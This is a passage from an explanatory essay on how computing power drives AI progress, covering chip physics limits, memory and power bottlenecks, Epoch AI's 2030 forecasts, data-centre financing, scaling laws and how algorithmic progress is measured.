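where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, to 0.7 of the old value. Capacitance falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while the clock can run 1.43 times as fast, so the power per transistor falls to 0.49. About twice as many transistors now fit into the same area. The chip gives off the same heat as before, but it has twice the transistors and each is 43% faster.

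This stopped around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, they also have to lower its threshold voltage, above which it turns on. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold can increase that leakage as much as tenfold. If the voltage stays fixed while the transistor's dimensions shrink to 0.7 times their previous size, each square millimetre produces 43% more heat at the same clock speed, and twice as much if the clock speed rises in proportion.

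Clock speeds therefore levelled off. Intel sold a processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, while Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, runs at less than 2 billion. Chip designers instead used the extra transistors for many slower circuits that work at the same time, as in GPUs. They also let chips draw more power and produce more heat. Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, drew up to 300 watts, and the H100 draws up to 700. The end of Dennard scaling stopped the growth of clock speed but not of price-performance, and it made electricity and cooling a larger part of the cost of computing.

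### The minimum energy of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, also at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules for a single bit. The H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second using 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. This is about 240 million times Landauer's limit for a single bit. According to Epoch AI, the operations that AI chips perform per joule rose by 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate the gap would take 78 years to close.

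Ordinary chips would reach a limit sooner. One multiplication passes through about 1,000 logic gates, each of which discards information. Each gate must also use far more than the minimum energy to keep random heat from flipping its output. The chance of such an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a gate that uses 60 kT fails about once in 10^26 operations. A chip with 10^11 transistors and a billion cycles a second needs an error rate that low to run for a week or two without a fault. A thousand gates at 60 kT each use 2.5 × 10^−16 joules. The H100 uses about 2,800 times as much, a gap that would close in 32 years if efficiency improved by 28% a year. These numbers are rough and leave out the energy needed to charge the wires between gates, so the practical limit is probably nearer still.

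Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid it by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards to clear them. Such reversible machines have to run slowly to save energy, and Nvidia's chips do not use the method. Cooling a chip lowers the limit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves. The limit could eventually stop progress in computing per joule, but companies could still increase total computing power by building more chips and power stations.

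### Memory and connections between chips

A chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached it, and for decades engineers have sped up arithmetic more than the movement of data. The P100 could perform about 29 16-bit operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory. The H100 can perform about 300, so a program has to reuse each byte about ten times as often to keep the chip busy. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip reads each two-byte parameter (one of the numbers the model learned in training) and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition, leaving more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. AI companies avoid this by serving many users at once, so that the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

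According to a Stanford course page, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data, grows 28% a year, and the bandwidth of connections between chips grows 35%. The peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown 62% a year. If the trends in peak speed and memory bandwidth held, the ratio of the first to the second would double about every three years.

The main remedy for slow data movement is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). As SemiAnalysis explains, ordinary memory chips are cheap and dense but deliver data slowly, while SRAM, the fastest kind, stores too little for its size. HBM is a compromise in which manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor. It has worked well recently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first measure accounts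 for memory and communication between chips, which suggests that data movement improved faster than arithmetic that year. But one year is short compared with a trend of decades, and HBM has become scarce.

Delays set another limit on training. A developer divides the training data into batches, and thousands of chips can work on one batch together, but each batch has to wait for the one before it. Within a batch, the calculations also pass through the model's layers in order. The shortest possible training time is therefore

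number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the delay for servers with eight chips each. A matrix multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the results took another 9.2. Each layer needs eight such steps per batch, so the delay per layer was about 110 microseconds. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, where signals have to cross between many servers, it would be about 400 microseconds. With that delay, the largest possible nine-month training run with batches of 60 million tokens (word fragments) is about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

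Developers can raise this limit by using larger batches, until further increases stop helping the model learn, or by linking more chips within each server. The estimate assumed eight chips per server, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell racks already connect 72.

### More researchers for each doubling

Moore's law is a record of what engineers achieved, and they achieved it with ever more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more. They added up the research spending of chip makers and of the companies that supply their equipment, then divided it by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The result is an "effective number of researchers", which does not rise merely because pay does. They then calculated

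research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

Chip density grew steadily by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year. If only as many researchers as in 1971 had worked on 2014 chips, they would have raised density by about 2% a year, doubling it in 36 years instead of two.

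A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. It responds to an earlier estimate that the number of researchers had grown 25-fold. The comment argues that, since chips had become about 32 million times as dense, it is unsurprising that doubling density again took 25 times as much work as the first doubling. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change the forecast, because the industry has still had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the trend going.

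So far the market has grown fast enough to pay for the increasing research effort, and AI has added a new source of income. If research effort stopped growing, chips would still improve, but more and more slowly. The calculation covers only transistor density, and chip designers have also made chips faster in other ways, such as by building circuits for AI.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years of that growth would bring them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. For each of four constraints (electricity, chip production, data and delays), Epoch AI estimated the largest possible training run.

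| Constraint | Supply available to one training run in 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

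"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the most likely constraint, followed by chip production. It leaves open whether anyone would pay for such a run, since the computers would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

However much computing developers can buy, they need enough training data to use it well. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds roughly 30 times as much. If developers enlarge the model in proportion to the data, 30 times the data allows about 900 times the computing, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected images and video to raise this limit. Text written by AI models could raise it further, though using it might double the computing needed for a given model. The estimate for data was the least certain of all, with a high end more than 1,000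 times its low end.

More than two years later, growth is at least on schedule. Fourfold growth a year from August 2024 would lead to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on a discussion forum, estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure is the site's estimated capacity, not the compute used for a model OpenAI has trained there. From that level, fourfold growth a year would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. If training compute instead keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, runs would reach the lower end of the limit set by delays around 2031.

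### Chip factories and high-bandwidth memory

An AI chip needs a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins them through a thin layer of wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the processors and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A shortage of processors, HBM or packaging delays production of the finished chip.

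The main bottleneck in AI chip production has shifted from advanced packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the components that went to the four leading US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these companies used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, but by the second half of 2025 the four companies were taking almost the entire world supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because new chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In two years, HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from half to two-thirds. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

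Wafers have been easier to get because most of them go into phones and other products. The four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid other buyers for more. Without new factories, their wafer use could grow at most ninefold. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious constraint as Nvidia's next chips move to a newer process that AI companies will share with other customers.

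These shortages have not kept production below the 2024 forecast. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100%, and the speed of each new chip by 44%. Together, these rates imply that new computing capacity would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Actual sales have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range. Supply was still rising quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

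### Electric power

Epoch AI worked out the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP from a run that Meta had described. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. With cooling, networking and other equipment, each chip accounts for 1,700 watts, so the total was 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power by a factor of 24, and

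27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

or about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using a little over 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

Supplying electricity for more chips is affordable but slow. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas power stations for the chips would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. A gas or solar plant can be built in less than two years, but a new power station in the US had recently waited five years on average for permission to connect to the grid. Transmission lines take about ten years to build, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive.

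Companies get round the limits of the grid by building beside power stations or generating their own electricity. They can also spread one training run over several regions. A signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking US data centres, and each update of the model would need two such trips. Even with this delay, 300 days would still allow 240 million updates, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The connections would have to carry far more data than a single present-day switch can handle, but Epoch AI judged that fixing this would cost little compared with the whole project.

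Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. From there, the same pace would bring the record to 6 gigawatts around 2029, within the time the forecast allowed. The record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, so computing per watt at the largest sites rose by about 43% a year, faster than the 28% Epoch AI assumed in the forecast. Both trends are based on a small number of sites, and the pause Epoch AI expects before the next much larger site could delay the rise to 6 gigawatts.

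### Longer waits for larger projects

Power stations and chip factories take time to build, even when the money is available. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an article for Epoch AI, Second and Ho (2025) argue that the lead time, meaning the time between planning a project and being able to use it, grows with the size of the investment. They estimate the lead time at each scale.

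| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

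On these figures, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time (eight months, by a calculation near the end of the article). Second and Ho expect investors to wait for the returns from one step before paying for the next, so longer lead times mean slower growth. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and this amount was growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace a company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Second and Ho expect this around 2035 because lead times will lengthen.

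The slowdown had not appeared in the leading companies' spending by late 2026, and the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years. Investors did not wait for each step to pay off, and Anthropic shortened the process by having several developers build at the same time. However, Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Second and Ho also thought that AI companies could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their computers. Their argument will be tested more strongly when growth depends on chip factories that nobody has started to build.

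### Paying for the growth

Large technology companies have paid for most data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle since early 2023. Capital spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If these trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

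Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that five big technology companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centres, in the first nine months of the year, while their cash flow was $542.9 billion. Spending had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the same companies had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending. They cut share buybacks by 83%.

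Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta well before Epoch AI had projected, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and −$33.5 billion at Amazon, but still $18.6 billion at Microsoft. A $5.2 billion European fine accounts for part of Alphabet's shortfall. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies, these five and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

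To increase capital spending beyond this point, the companies need more money than their cash flow provides. They can draw on savings, sell shares or borrow. If both trends continued, spending would be 38% above cash flow one year after the crossing and 91% above after two years. The Bank of England estimates that the companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). This is about 8% of all the bonds that companies with good credit ratings issue.

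Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are willing to finance AI compute. It cites deals for Anthropic worth nearly $50 billion, part of a building programme that the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from every chip, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last. They lent another $15.2 billion for data centres, where Google guarantees part of the rent.

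The deals show that an AI company can borrow many times what it could pay from its own income if a richer supplier backs it. They also fit the description in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, of financing that is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warns that such links make trouble in one place more likely to spread. Google, for example, guarantees Anthropic's obligations to its landlords while its parent company, Alphabet, is spending more than it takes in. Epoch AI's conclusion that money is not the immediate limit was sound for 2026, but a fall in confidence could hit the AI companies, their suppliers and their lenders together.

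### How much growth would remain

Power, factories, construction and money all limit how many chips companies can buy and run. The table shows how fast the computing capacity of the chips sold each year would grow at different rates of spending, assuming price-performance keeps rising 49% a year and AI's share of capital spending stays the same.

| Growth of spending per year | Growth of computing bought per year | Doubling time | Increase over five years |
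|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, the trend in capital spending | 2.5× | 9 months | about 100-fold |
| 23%, the trend in operating cash flow | 1.8× | 14 months | about 21-fold |
| None | 1.5× | 1.7 years | about 7-fold |

The growth rate in the top row matches that of chip sales since 2024, but it cannot continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. If that investment grew 70% a year, it would pass 10% of GDP within about four years. If lenders withdrew, the companies would have to fund their investment from their own cash flow, and growth would drop to the rate in the middle row, or lower if the AI companies among their customers could no longer pay.

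Even the bottom row assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate. If spending stayed flat, the chip industry would have less reason to double its research effort every decade, and Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that progress would then slow. Physical limits would allow perhaps three more decades of efficiency gains in ordinary chips at the recent rate, but those gains also depend on customers being willing to pay for each new generation.

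## How more computing power produces more capable AI

Developers turn computing power into more capable AI in four ways. They train larger models, run more experiments, let a model compute for longer before it answers, and run more copies of it at once. All four also depend on software, so hardware accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Larger training runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, and the loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers call the relationship a scaling law:

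L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is training compute and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller models. The law holds only if developers split the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data.

The exponent α is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found 0.093 for small models, while a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−α, which is 0.81 with the lower exponent and 0.70 with the higher one. Suppose E is 1.9, as in the 2025 paper, and a model has a loss of 2.9. With the lower exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss to 2.71. The probability the model typically gives to the correct token, e^−L, then rises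 from 5.5% to 6.7%. Halving the removable loss would take about 1,700 times the compute with the lower exponent, or about 90 times with the higher one.

Each equal improvement therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) applies this to a developer with a fixed physical budget. The total computing done after ten years would be only ten times the total after one year if efficiency never improved, but about 75 times if it doubled every two years.

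Small changes in loss can produce large changes in test scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and found that among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. A model that scores 50% would score 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. A model that scores 90% would reach only 95% with ten times. Compute is now growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

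Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. This share may be too high because it reflects a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute between the best model in their data for 2023 and the best for early 2025, whereas fivefold growth a year gives a 25-fold increase in two years. Over the same period, improvements in method that all developers shared had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80% of the combined gain if it grew 5,000-fold, but only about 60% if it grew 25-fold.

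### More experiments

Before the final training run that produces a released model, developers compare methods on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how companies divide their research computing. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public, and Epoch AI had already estimated OpenAI's from press reports. To price the Chinese companies' final runs, Denain and Wu used the formula

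cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves.

| Company | Period | Research spending on computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

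Between 77% and 90% of the money thus went to experiments and other research. MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models and falls to about 12% without them. The figures measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

The compute used to train a released model can be a poor guide to the total compute used to develop it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Its projected spending on research compute nevertheless rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

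Some experiments also have to be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory with few chips can therefore have the same ideas as one with more chips but be unable to test which of them work at large scale.

### More computing per answer

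In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They use far more computing power per question than earlier models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that on some science and mathematics tests, the switch to reasoning improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

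In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated how much progress came from spending more on each answer. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, improved only about half as fast. Higher spending mattered much less for mathematics and software tests. Although the price per token mostly fell, the cost of running the leading models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year because the models became larger and wrote much more. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

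Letting a model use more computing power to answer questions also has diminishing returns. Its test score rises roughly with the logarithm of that computing power until the score nears the maximum.

### More copies at once

A developer that has trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two. A cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate 45 trillion in the same time, at the same utilisation. If the training took three months, that is 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for more than 100,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text, so the real number would be lower, perhaps by half or more.

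*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the copies as a workforce of AI researchers. Better methods increase this workforce without new chips. Tadepalli's central estimate is that a fixed stock of chips can do 2.5 times as much work each year on tasks that AI can already perform, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5 times.

However, running more copies of an AI model does not make up for missing ability. Many economic models of research simply add up the work of all researchers. Tadepalli objects that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong for students, it is probably wrong for copies of a weak AI model too. More copies speed up work the model can already do, but tasks beyond its ability may require a better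 model.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing. If a new method needs only a third of the training compute, then a developer who keeps the old budget gets the results of a run three times as large. Forecasters combine the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

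*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, multiplying the growth from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year when algorithms improve threefold, and 50-fold when they improve tenfold. After five years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 400. One prominent forecast of human-level AI has already turned out too late because it assumed too low a rate of algorithmic improvement.

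One way to measure the rate is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fit a trend line to them. Another is to fit a statistical model of compute, release date and performance to many models. In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied such methods to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months. This became the standard figure, although an updated calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

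In December 2025 Aaron Scher published a much higher estimate. He drew lines through recent models at several levels of performance and found a median improvement of 16-fold a year. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. But lines through a few models can give absurd results, and one of Scher's had a slope of 30,000-fold a year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year, so xAI had probably just used its compute less efficiently.

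The same comparison shows a weakness in the statistical approach. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, also makes progress look faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied for about 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the computing used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the computing needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it does not let developers reach a new level of ability with the same computing, so Scher's rate may be too high for forecasting the best models.

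Other researchers measure efficiency from prices. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can run them, and then divided out the improvement in hardware. After these adjustments, the cost still fell by a factor of about three each year.

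A 2025 study by Cottier and colleagues found that prices per token fell between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year. This measure doesn't account for newer models using many more tokens for each answer. The study also began earlier and had far fewer models for each test.

| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Computing for the main stage of training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
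| Scher, 2025 | Training compute, recent models | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Computing to run a model | 3× | not given |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar estimates: the standard one, the price-based one, and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They correspond to costs halving every six to eight months. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard estimate measures the cost of training a model and the price-based one measures the cost of running it. The data support a severalfold improvement each year, but not a precise rate.

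### Whether better algorithms need more hardware

Multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic growth treats the two as independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small versions of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and removing later improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

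The gain over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose that the removable loss falls as C^−α for the old design and as C^−β for the new one, where β is larger. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs an amount proportional to C^(β/α). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so

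efficiency gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

Because β is the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing as developers buy more computing power, even if nobody invents anything else. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out in 2022, multiplied that by another 3.7. These two changes made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the total gain since 2012, which was 3,360-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

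The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same kind of model every year, using more compute each time. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

If 88% of a threefold yearly algorithmic gain really depended on larger training runs, and compute stopped growing, the gain would fall to a factor of 3^0.12 a year, or about 14%. This is an extreme case. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extend the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent would change them greatly. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning.

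Better data may account for much of the rest. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling all progress not due to compute "algorithmic progress". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. For training runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The overall improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, perhaps because the runs were too small to show gains that appear at scale.

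Data might keep improving without larger computers, which would weaken the case that hardware drives most AI progress. However, Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything. They also think that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Measuring efficiency at a fixed scale misses this benefit, which only helps developers who have enough chips for a large run.

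### The objection that hardware is useless without software

Like Chalmers, Vinge recognised that software could hold AI back, even though he based his own forecast on hardware. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), which considered what might prevent the singularity, suggested that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. The signs of such a failure would be that large software projects collapsed, demand for hardware fell behind Moore's law, and software became too weak to support radical hardware research. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) described a future in which hardware levels off and programmers either dig through old code or reinvent it.

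Vinge's logarithm describes fairly well how test performance depends on training compute. Every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer. But compute has grown exponentially, so progress has been steady, as it was in chess. Demand for hardware did not weaken either, and the computing capacity of the AI chips sold has grown much faster than Moore's law.

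Defenders of the hardware argument reply that abundant computing makes the right software easier to find. The record since 2012 supports this well. If some methods show their value only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, researchers with small computers may discard them. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning methods and training on human ratings of a model's answers would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), but became important in models thousands of times larger.

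Even so, hardware alone could not have produced the progress. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a 2012-style model trained with 2023 levels of compute would perform only as well as a 2023-style model trained with about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/3,360 as much compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With old software, AI would still have improved as hardware did, but much more slowly.

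### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of cheap computing power that exists before the software that can exploit it. If computers are already fast enough for human-level AI and only a good algorithm is missing, whoever finds the algorithm can immediately run it on a huge number of chips, and AI ability may jump. If the algorithm is found first but needs faster chips, ability is likely to rise only as fast as the hardware improves. A long delay in software could therefore make human-level AI arrive later but more suddenly.

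Something like an overhang existed in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two gaming GPUs. Over the next decade, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about ten-million-fold. Price-performance would have risen only about 17-fold in that time if it doubled about every two and a half years. Most of the increase came from running more chips for longer, so AI researchers in 2012 were using a tiny fraction of the computing that the world could supply.

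Developers took more than a decade to use the rest of the available computing power, which counts against a sudden jump. Companies first had to become willing to pay for it, and engineers had to learn to keep thousands of chips working on a single model. Each larger training run also gave developers evidence about whether the next would be worth the money.

Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise more than twice as fast with reasoning models, which developers could run on the chips they already had. The rise was still steady, with no sudden jump.

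By late 2026, the largest developers were buying chips as fast as manufacturers could make them, which left little idle capacity for a much larger training run. There can still be an overhang in the capacity to run copies, because chips that run one model can run a better one as soon as it is ready. The number of copies would be limited at first, since the best new models have been increasingly expensive to use. If efficiency then improved threefold a year, a rate estimated from price data, the same chips could run nine times as many copies two years later.

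## Estimating human-level AI from the computing power of the brain

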